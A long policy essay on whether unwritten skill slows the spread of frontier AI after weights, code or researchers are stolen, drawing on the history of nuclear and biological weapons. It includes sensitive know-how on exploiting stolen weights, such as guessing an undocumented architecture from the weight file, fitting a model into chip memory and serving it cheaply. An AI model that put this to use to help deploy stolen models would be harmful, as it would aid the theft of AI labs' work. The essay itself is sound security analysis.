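# Unwritten know-how as a brake on the spread of frontier AI

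## What can be stolen, and what skill may still be missing

Tacit know-how is skill that people have but have not written down. They learn it by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Codified method is knowledge set out in papers, code, manuals or configuration files, which a stranger can copy without meeting the author. Scholars of nuclear and biological weapons have argued that missing know-how slows the spread of a technology even after the documents have leaked. The same argument now appears in debates about frontier AI models, which RAND, a US research organisation, defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. If the argument holds, someone who steals a laboratory's files will still lack some of the skill its staff have.

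### How a model is made

Work on such a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each next one. Every error shifts the model's weights a little. These numbers, saved as files, end up holding whatever the model can do. Pretraining takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, most of it from specialised chips. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds openly available models, needed 384 high-end chips for nearly a month to train even SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights.

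Before that month began, the team had to choose a design and a mixture of training text, and published research did not settle those choices. One paper recommended that a quarter of the mixture be computer code. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the team tried this, saw the model get clearly worse on English tests, and settled on a tenth. It learned this through ablations, small trial runs that change one thing at a time. No team can try everything, so much of the skill lies in guessing which trials are worth the compute.

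Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something people can use. Developers show it good answers, train it to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rated higher, and reward it for solving problems. They need judgement to decide what to reward and how to tell whether the model has improved. Test scores do not reveal every problem. The SmolLM3 team discovered only by chatting with half-finished versions of the model that its own software had deleted every system message, the text that sets a model's instructions, from the training data.

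The last step is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model for users. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across several. They also decide how coarsely they can round the weights to save money without making the answers worse. This work is demanding, but it is closer to ordinary software engineering than the earlier steps are.

### Five things an outsider can obtain

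The weights are the most obvious target for theft. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out "non-trivial but possible". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that whoever has the file has the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars behind them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file itself, so anyone can get that model's abilities legally.

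Thieves can also copy code and documents, including training software, configuration files, run logs and internal messages. Training datasets are files too, so they can be stolen the same way. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US laboratories, and Toner judged that much of it was probably usable for training.

Algorithmic insights are techniques or pieces of design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some need tens of thousands of lines of code. Others, such as the attention mechanism used in nearly every current language model, could leak through an overheard phone call, according to experts at the workshop reported in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper also gives a hypothetical example of what an insight is worth. If someone had stolen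 the method of training models on human feedback before its inventors published it, the theft would not have given them a model to run, but it would have made every model they trained afterwards more useful.

A researcher who changes employer takes along secrets, which Toner says often amount to a few sentences, and also habits and instincts that nobody could put into words. A secret that a researcher can repeat in conversation is not tacit know-how, even if it has never been written down. An employer who wants the habits and instincts has to hire the researcher and then wait while colleagues learn from that person.

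The last thing that can be stolen is a model's outputs, which any paying customer can collect. Training a second model on them is called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes it as a way to replicate the first model's knowledge and capabilities. According to Toner, however, distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model. It supplies training data that lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of work, but the developer still has to do the rest.

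### What the files leave out

One decision during SmolLM3's training illustrates the tacit know-how involved in training models. The main run had gone smoothly for two days and about a trillion tokens, with the model's error rate falling and its test scores rising. But when the team compared it with saved versions of their previous model, which was little more than half the size, the new model was behind at the same point in training.

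The team had already tested the design and the data, so it suspected one of the few things it had not checked, the software that split the model between two chips. The engineers trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version came out worse. A bug had given both halves of the model the same random starting numbers. Fixing it took a few lines of code, but deciding what to do with the run was harder. Many faults, such as a sudden jump in the error rate, can be repaired midway. This one had damaged the model from the first step, and Hugging Face expected that continuing would produce a model no better than the old one at almost twice the training cost, so it abandoned the run and started again.

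Anyone can now copy the corrected lines of code. A thief could not have copied the team's sense that a model improving on every chart was improving too slowly, or its readiness to write off the work already done. In an earlier scare on the same project, the team recognised a noisy error curve because it had met a similar bug years before. But the know-how also depended on files a thief could have taken, since without the saved versions of the previous model the team would have had nothing to compare the new one against. By publishing the whole story, Hugging Face has turned a piece of tacit know-how into codified method, and others can do the same by writing theirs down.

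### Using, adapting, building a successor

Much of the disagreement about stolen AI comes from running together three aims that need very different amounts of skill.

Using a model means running it as it stands. Case studies in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimated what this took for BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. In three months, one very good computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could set it up and generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of compute. Those figures date from 2022 and today's leading models are far larger, so the cost has changed.

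Adapting a model means training it further, which is called fine-tuning when the training is small, and it can be cheap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that in March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on sample outputs of an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. They had both weights and outputs, two of the five things, and needed little else.

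Finished weights help a thief much less in training a better successor than in running the stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weights, which give a thief a capability to deploy at once, from insights, which give the capacity to build but are useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineering talent to act on them. Rethink Priorities thought that even matching GPT-3 required a core team with at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of weights. Tacit know-how can therefore make it harder for a thief to build a successor without preventing use of the stolen model.

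### What counts as a brake, and on whom

The word "brake" is similarly ambiguous. Missing skill may stop an actor altogether. It may only delay the actor, which is usually measured by the lag between a capability's first appearance and the actor's reaching the same level. Or it may leave the actor with a worse result for the same money, as would have happened to Hugging Face if nobody had noticed the bug.

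A long delay before a model is replicated does not necessarily mean that the skill was slow to acquire. Meta took 23 months after OpenAI's paper to publish the first successful replication of GPT-3, but Rethink Priorities ranked compute as the main obstacle to building such models and expertise second. Waiting also made replication cheaper. Meta's final training run cost roughly a seventh of OpenAI's, partly because chips had improved and others had published their tools and methods. Google's DeepMind laboratory had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months. It already had the engineers, data and chips, and seems to have lacked mainly the conviction that such a model was worth building.

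Who the actor is matters as much. Rethink Priorities estimated that with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, it estimated, a team could afford failed runs, and four people with two years of collective experience would be enough. These estimates are rough and old, but extra compute can probably still make up for some missing skill. This favours a rival state with many chips, which can learn from its failures. A middle power, with fewer chips and fewer people who have trained a large model, has less room for error. A company may be short of chips or skilled people, but it can hire, and it can often copy a competitor's outputs for the price of an ordinary subscription. A criminal or terrorist group has little reason to build a successor model. It wants to use or adapt an existing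 one, which does not require pretraining skill. It might also sell a stolen insight to a better-equipped actor.

### Two opposed claims

On one view, a thief's lack of skill protects a laboratory even after a theft. The thief has the finished model but not the ability to make another, and in a fast-moving field the model soon becomes outdated. Published papers don't supply the missing skill, because they are tidied up afterwards. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, a member of the SmolLM3 team, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model a year, so a thief with no training runs of its own would not be building that skill.

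The opposing view is that files and papers now contain nearly all the necessary know-how. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that other developers commonly matched or beat new results within one to two years, and that the technical barriers "can often be low", since many of the best models relied on simple techniques and free data. The manuals have improved since then. One free manual has about 30,000 words and summarises more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. AI may also help people write down know-how faster. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that language models can extract tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and pass it to novices, though it concerns expertise in general rather than AI training.

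Hugging Face supplies ammunition to both camps. The same playbook that describes the ruined run also says that two or three people could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3. But it means people with enough compute, and Llama 3 was about a year and a half old by then. The 2023 observation has a similar limit, because it describes a period when developers published most of their methods. A manual records what its authors learned on the last run, and at the frontier the next run is bigger. Hugging Face reports that training instabilities become more frequent with scale and that nobody fully understands them. Much of the dispute therefore turns on whether laboratories generate new unwritten skill faster than somebody writes the old skill down, and that is hard to settle in the abstract. Actual cases are a better guide, provided one asks the same things of each:

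1. What did the actor obtain: weights, code and documents, insights, people, outputs, or some mixture?
2. What was still missing for the aim it had, whether that was using the model, adapting it or building a successor?
3. How long did the missing part take to acquire, and did the actor get it by practice, by hiring or by copying?
4. What else held the actor back, compute above all, that would have done so even if its people had known everything?

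## Nuclear and biological weapons: the cases the argument comes from

The idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, according to the sociologist Harry Collins (2001). Polanyi summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists could not explain how they stay upright, and children learn to ride by practicing, not by reading instructions. Polanyi thought that scientific work depends on skills of the same kind.

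Collins had looked for such skills in laboratories in the early 1970s. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

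Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, using sources that included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to make one. Often the first attempt after a visit failed, and they had to go back with more questions.

Their hosts could not always help, because they did not know which features of the laser mattered. One laboratory gave another the equations for the curved electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the second laboratory found impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

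Some of the knowledge missing from the papers was tacit in the strict sense, but the scientists had chosen to leave some of it out. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Researchers at competing universities answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The literature later improved, and by the time Collins wrote, one article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Researchers at an American university were trying to build a laser from it, but they began by telephoning the people who wrote it to ask about the tolerances.

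### The argument about nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied the idea to nuclear weapons and challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

The argument's first premise is that skills pass from person to person, so a skill dies out if no new generation learns it, even if documents about it survive. Anyone who wants it back has to develop it again, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier than it was the first time. The second premise, which is more contested, is that designing and building a nuclear weapon takes this kind of skill as well as physics, diagrams and instructions. If both premises hold and all design and production stopped for perhaps two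 generations, later builders would have to reinvent the weapon even with every document intact. A state that obtains another state's bomb design today is in a similar position, and this version of the argument is the one relevant to stolen AI.

Most of the article defends the contested premise, partly with the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by the spring of 1943, and most of the later work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple, such as casting unfamiliar metals and making precisely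 shaped explosives. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of the knowledge the physicists lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers' computer programs could be a million lines long, but designers still called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on experience to know which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic".

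The designers interviewed had a motive to stress the importance of judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which would have left them with little but computer programs to rely on. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the computer specialists did not claim the programs were enough, though they might have wanted to. A more serious problem is that the designers worked on compact, highly refined warheads, built close to the point where small changes make them fail. A first bomb can be large and crude, so the interviews are weaker evidence about the skill needed to build one.

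### Copying the American bomb

The spread of the weapon to other countries is a more direct test, because some of them started with much of the American design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet intelligence courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. Later that year the material reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work. His group was already developing its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

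The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb in 1949. Khariton had asked for 70 people for the first design centre and was questioned for wanting so many, but he ended up with many times that number. By his account, Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Besides papers, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a working manual from memory. But they had not seen every part of the work there, and they could know what a component should look like without knowing how to make it. They changed the design twice.

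| Programme | What it had from earlier programmes | Began | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's description and diagram | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Scientists from Los Alamos and their manual | 1947 | 1952 |
| France | No known design help | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | about 1955 | 1964 |

Every later programme took longer than the first. Pakistan apparently had trouble too, although US officials said China had given it a complete, tested design. One official reportedly said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

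The dates do not show how much missing skill slowed these countries, however, because each also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. One account of the Soviet effort that they quote lists the creation of an entire atomic industry before it mentions training qualified people. Fuchs's information, together with the official history the US government published in 1945, did save the Soviet team work by giving it the confidence to drop some of the approaches the Americans had pursued in parallel.

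Some of the historical evidence counts against the importance of tacit knowledge. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if essential skills were available only at Los Alamos. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had the Los Alamos documents and failed in its first two tests in 1953, but it was deliberately trying something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb also became quicker, taking the United States seven years and China three.

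Iraq tried to make up for missing know-how with purchases. From the mid-1970s it acquired specialised furnaces, presses, measuring equipment and computer programs relevant to weapons, and its researchers searched the open literature thoroughly. By 1991 it still had no bomb. Assessments after the Gulf War blamed a lack of skilled personnel, which held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design. But Israel had bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply Iraq's plutonium, leaving Iraq with the harder route of enriching uranium. Even the case that best shows the limits of purchased equipment therefore involves a shortage of material as well as a shortage of skill.

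### Designing without producing

An American project, the Nth Country Experiment, separated the two. It was named for the question of which country, the "Nth", would get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden, who had not worked on weapons either, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

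To avoid giving the three physicists unwritten hints, the organisers kept them apart from the rest of the staff and insisted on written communication. Even an expert's raised eyebrow might have told the physicists that they were on the right track. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documentation. The physicists submitted their design in December 1966. Livermore assessed it in a hypothetical test the following April, and James Frank, who edited the laboratory's reports on the experiment, later told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its force would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

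This is strong evidence that by the 1960s the knowledge needed for a basic design was in the open literature. But the physicists had the advantage over Los Alamos of knowing that a bomb was possible. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified documents on the project, also reports that Frank doubted whether just any three physicists could have done it, and that these three were in the top quarter of American doctorates in their subject. Livermore staff ran calculations for them on the laboratory's computers, using only methods available in the open literature.

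The organisers left out most of the work that had occupied the Los Alamos staff. Dobson and colleagues write that they ignored the production of nuclear material and excluded engineering and fabrication problems. An appendix to the project's main report did estimate what production would involve, typically $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, then about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. A 2012 post about the experiment on the blog Restricted Data points out that the participants had not built an atomic bomb in any sense.

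The experiment therefore refutes only part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's case. It showed that a small, able team could replace the design knowledge of the 1940s by reading. Nobody built the device, so nobody tested whether the team could also have replaced the machinists and explosives workers. Dennis's article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a state needs before tacit knowledge becomes an issue: nuclear material, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to run a large construction project.

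### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need far less industry than nuclear ones, so a lack of skill should matter more, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that it does. Living material changes as people grow, store and handle it, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. She adds that a group builds skill only if its members stay together and talk openly about what went wrong, which is difficult in a secret programme.

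The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with university training in science. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin but killed nobody. Its deadly attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used sarin, a chemical weapon. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for decades and still had trouble moving work from one site to another. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the written procedures were not enough, and the new site needed experienced staff from the old one.

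Aum is weak evidence about biology in general, since it was a secretive group under an erratic leader, and a better-run organisation with the same training might have got further. The Soviet case is stronger evidence because the usual explanations, a lack of money or scientists, do not apply. But the Soviet Union did get its weapons, so the missing know-how only delayed a state that had time and staff.

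AI models might now supply some of the advice that used to require an experienced colleague. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Of those with help from language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five. With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit from the models. It suggests that beginners seldom complete such work with either kind of help. It does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist, and it used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

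### How far the comparison carries over to AI

For someone who wants only to use a stolen model, the comparison with the bomb mostly fails. Fuchs's diagram described an object that Soviet engineers still had to make, whereas a file of weights is the finished object. Stealing a working warhead would be a closer parallel, but a warhead explodes once, and a thief can copy weights without limit. The copies are also exact, so nobody has to judge whether they are the same. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe designers who had to make that judgement about warheads built to the same design, because materials vary and production workers fill gaps in the specifications as best they can.

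A finished model can also do skilled work itself, unlike a bomb design, which is useless until skilled people act on it. For example, a person who cannot program can ask the model for a program. This advantage is smaller for physical work. Someone who asks a model how to carry out a laboratory procedure still has to carry it out, which is the situation Hong and colleagues tested.

Training a successor is closer to running a production plant. It takes a scarce input, chips, and people who can deal with unforeseen faults. Like weapons designers, AI developers use small trials and approximate calculations to predict the results of very expensive full-scale runs, and they get few chances to check those predictions. A team with stolen weights and code but no experience of large training runs would resemble Khariton's in 1945. It would know that the goal was achievable and could skip some dead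 ends, but it would still have most of the work to do. Chips also make the evidence harder to interpret, as plutonium did, because a delay such as Meta's in replicating GPT-3 may reflect a shortage of material rather than missing know-how.

The skill of training models is probably easier to acquire than the skill of building bombs. Weapons designers most wanted instruments inside the device, but instruments there would have stopped it from working. Engineers training a model can record what happens throughout a run, then go back to a saved version and try again. Copied code will also run on similar machines, whereas bomb makers needed skilled machinists even after they had computer-controlled tools. Most newcomers to nuclear weapons had little or no contact with anyone who had designed a working one, but a company short of training skill can read published manuals and hire people who have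 trained models.

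## Running and adapting a model whose weights have got out

Someone who only wants to use a stolen model doesn't need the skill to train one, but still has to work out its design, fit it into the memory of many chips, find software that can run it, make it fast and cheap enough to be worth using, and keep it running. The difficulty depends mainly on the model's size and how closely its design resembles that of models already public.

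### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and let researchers apply for copies. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications. VICE called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

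Outsiders had the model running almost at once. By 4 March, a user quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* had loaded the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, into about 22 GB of graphics memory, which a top gaming card of the time could supply. Three weeks after the leak, a volunteer submitted a package of llama.cpp, a free program for running the model, to a free software collection. Graves (2023), in *LLaMA.cpp*, explained that because anyone could download the weights, the program let people run the whole model on their own computers.

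These people had a small model and a lot of help from Meta, which had described the design in a paper and prepared the files for outside researchers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, takes up about seventy times as much memory as the smallest LLaMA model, and a model stolen from a laboratory might come with no documentation.

### Working out the design

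A weight file consists of many tables of numbers. In its 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND named only two things that a thief needs besides the file: enough compute to run the model, and the architecture, meaning the kind and order of the calculations that use the tables. RAND thought that a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The architecture is also easier to steal than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and many more employees need to know it.

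Commenters in a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, considered a thief who had only the weights file. The file normally lists the name and dimensions of each table of weights, which reveal much about the layers. It may not record the simple functions that the model applies between tables, but one commenter suggested trying the standard ones in turn and keeping whichever gave the best test results. Another estimated that the work would take between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many unpublished inventions the design contained. The same commenter recalled that outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's Gemma model working properly, even with a paper and a faulty program to start from.

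These are guesses, and the range is too wide to be much use. But the thief can easily check each attempt to reproduce the model's calculation by running the model on ordinary text, which it predicts much better when the calculation is right.

Kimi K3 illustrates what a thief might have to guess. Most language models keep a record of every token they have read. Most of K3's layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which develops a free program for running language models. Each layer also draws on a weighted mixture of results from earlier layers, and a separate program assembles every prompt out of exact control markers. None of this would be obvious from the weights alone. A thief who had also taken the code would not need to guess, and the forum's commenters thought anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal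 some of the code too.

### Fitting the model into memory

A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 GB at one byte per weight. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, and a server usually holds eight, for a total of 1,128 GB. The model therefore fits on one server with 128 GB to spare, or 16 GB per chip.

Running a model takes more chip memory than its weights occupy. As the model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token, known as the KV cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text before writing each new word. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, and the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives sixteen H200s, or two servers, as the smallest workable unit at one byte per weight, with texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

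The other solution is compression. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the file to roughly 500 GB, so that one server is enough even for texts of 256,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*. A Hugging Face copy of the guide to Kimi K2.6, a 2026 version, gives a one-line command for running the model on one server. Developers of open models now often round the weights before publishing them.

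| Model | Weights | Size of the weights | Smallest H200 setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, one byte per weight | 1 trillion | about 1,000 GB | 16 chips |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, half a byte | 1 trillion | about 500 GB | 8 chips |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mixed rounding | 1.6 trillion | about 960 GB | 8 chips, with limits on length |
| Kimi K3, about half a byte | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 16 chips |

How well a model works depends on more than whether it fits in memory. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200 chips, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* limits the model's context to 800,000 tokens to leave room for the cache. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* limits it to about 86,000, also for lack of memory. Since the model and the type of chip are the same, much of the difference presumably comes from the settings.

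### Finding software that can run it

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains hundreds of blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them (16 out of 896 in Kimi K3). This reduces computation, but all the experts must still stay in memory, and the chips that hold them must constantly exchange data. The software company Red Hat (2025) contrasts the early method of splitting these models, which was simple to write and tune, with the "combinatorial explosion" of possible strategies for serving them at large scale.

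When a model copies an older design, someone who has its weights needs to write almost no new code to run it. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 model to save redevelopment work. It advised people whose software did not yet support K2 to change one label in a settings file, so that the software would treat K2 as a DeepSeek model.

Kimi K3 needed far more work. Serving software normally reuses its work on text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. K3's running summaries broke that method, so the vLLM team had to redesign its memory management around them, and Nvidia engineers wrote some of the new routines. The team had everything ready on release day because Moonshot had shared the architecture beforehand. Even so, the team left the reuse of shared text off by default and warned that the model occasionally wrote its requests to outside tools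 in a format that K3's own software could not read.

A report posted on Hugging Face around the time of K3's release describes a single user's attempt to run the model on sixteen H200s. vLLM's published recipe was aimed mainly at newer chips, and it loaded about 130 GB of weights onto each H200 instead of the 98 GB the user expected. Doubling the number of chips barely changed the figure, so the user concluded that the software was copying part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it among them. The user then switched to SGLang, another free program, with settings that its developers had marked as unverified. SGLang worked after the user told the servers which network connection to use and moved some temporary files off a shared disk. Loading the model took 13 minutes.

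The user needed real but ordinary skill in running large computer systems. Nothing in the report required experience of training a model. The model ran slowly, at about 17 tokens a second for one request and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests.

### Matching DeepSeek's own speed

Making a large model run fast and cheaply takes more engineering than making it run at all. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used for any one token. In early 2025 the company also described how it served V3 and its sister model R1, and released several of the software libraries involved. On 5 May 2025 the SGLang team reported that it had nearly matched DeepSeek's speed on twelve servers with eight H100 chips each. The team explained its methods in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*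 (2025), on the website of the research group LMSYS.

To serve a request, a model first reads the prompt, which takes mostly calculation, and then writes the answer, which takes mostly memory. If the same chips do both, new prompts keep interrupting answers, so the team gave each stage its own servers. It also spread the experts across many chips. Each chip then held fewer weights and had room for more conversations, but some experts were used much more often than others, and the other chips had to wait for the ones holding them. DeepSeek had written a program that places spare copies of heavily used experts on other chips, and in the team's tests this made writing answers about 2.5 times faster. Another technique divided the work into two halves, so that the chips could calculate one half while sending data for the other.

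Each server processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second, for prompts of 2,000 tokens. Generation was up to five times faster than with the simple method of splitting the model. The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. In a closer comparison with DeepSeek's published tests, SGLang was about 20 per cent slower at processing input and 6.6 per cent slower at generating output, although the output test simulated one of DeepSeek's techniques rather than running it.

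These were benchmarks, not a service with customers. The team tested reading and writing separately, and it gave the balancing program the same kind of text it then used for measurement, a match that would not occur with real users. The chips took two to five seconds to begin an answer and then produced about ten tokens a second for each user. The setup could not handle long texts.

DeepSeek's published design left some things out. In SGLang's version, one communication step made the server's main processor wait, so starting that step too early left the AI chips idle. The SGLang team learned to give the chips their calculations first. Such details often go unwritten, but the team published this one along with all its code.

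The work was finished about two months after DeepSeek's disclosures and a little over four months after the release of the weights. The post names 45 contributors from eight teams, including some at Nvidia and LinkedIn, and a cloud company supplied the chips. The next adaptation was quicker. *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that a team got Kimi K2 running on 128 H200s in July 2025, the month Moonshot released it, at 24,000 output tokens a second per server. The developers of vLLM have since reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 on DeepSeek's models, or 17,600 per server, so the skill has spread beyond one project.

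Engineering can also make up for weaker chips. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, adapted SGLang to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and got 5,700 output tokens a second from each server with DeepSeek's R1. A year later engineers did the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the H20 has no circuits to process that model's half-byte weights directly. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives a top speed of 271 tokens a second for a single request, against 383.7 on the newer B300, which has about 45 times the peak compute for this work. The gap was small probably because writing one answer depends heavily on memory speed, where the B300 is only 1.67 times better. The engineers also wrote custom routines and tuned them to the pattern of real requests. One change, merging two steps of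 the calculation, raised output per chip by 44 per cent.

### How many users a group or a state could support

A small group might rent one server with eight H200s and run a model such as Kimi K2.6 at half a byte per weight. *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the load at about 43 simultaneous requests, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Another SemiAnalysis page gives the speed as 23 tokens a second for each user, faster than most people read. The server would write about 1,000 tokens a second, or 85 million a day. Small customers pay about $2.05 per chip per hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, so the server would cost $16.40 an hour, or about $144,000 a year. Each of the 43 users would cost 38 cents an hour.

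Larger models cost more to run. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison*, an H200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro processed about a third as many tokens a second, and each user got only 13 a second. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, an older chip that K3's official recipe does not list, and gives the price as $64 an hour.

Small groups also pay more per token. Different requests use different experts, so chips handling several requests at once have to read more of the model from memory. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, concludes that mixtures of experts need many more users than ordinary models to reach the same economies of scale. At $2.05 per chip per hour, the lone user's sixteen-chip K3 setup would cost about $540 per million tokens written with one request running, and about $62 with 54. The Kimi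 K2 team's figure was $0.21, but that was for a smaller model on 128 chips with many more requests running at once, and it counted only the servers that wrote the answers. A small group would find it hard to sell access at a competitive price, though it might not mind the cost if it only wanted a few agents for its own purposes.

Agents use much more memory than people chatting, because they accumulate files and the results of earlier steps. In the coding sessions replayed for SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median input was 88,000 tokens and one in ten was longer than 272,000. The working memory of the K3 setup held about 309,000 tokens, enough for three median-length sessions at once. Good software can run many more by moving a session to the server's ordinary memory while the agent waits for a tool to finish. In one test, SemiAnalysis kept 384 sessions running on eight B300s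 with 3 TB of ordinary memory. One or two rented servers could therefore support a few dozen people, or anything from a handful of agents to a few hundred, depending on the chips and the operator's skill.

A state with 10,000 H200s could run 1,250 such servers and support about 54,000 chat users on the same assumptions. This would cost about $107 million a year at $1.22 per chip per hour, SemiAnalysis's estimate for a very large owner. A well-tuned system could support more users. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats figures from DeepSeek, whose service generated 168 billion tokens in one day in February 2025, at 20 to 22 a second for each user. That is roughly 90,000 answers in progress at any moment, on an average of about 1,800 chips. DeepSeek's workload was lighter, since its model was smaller and more than half of the input was text the system had already processed.

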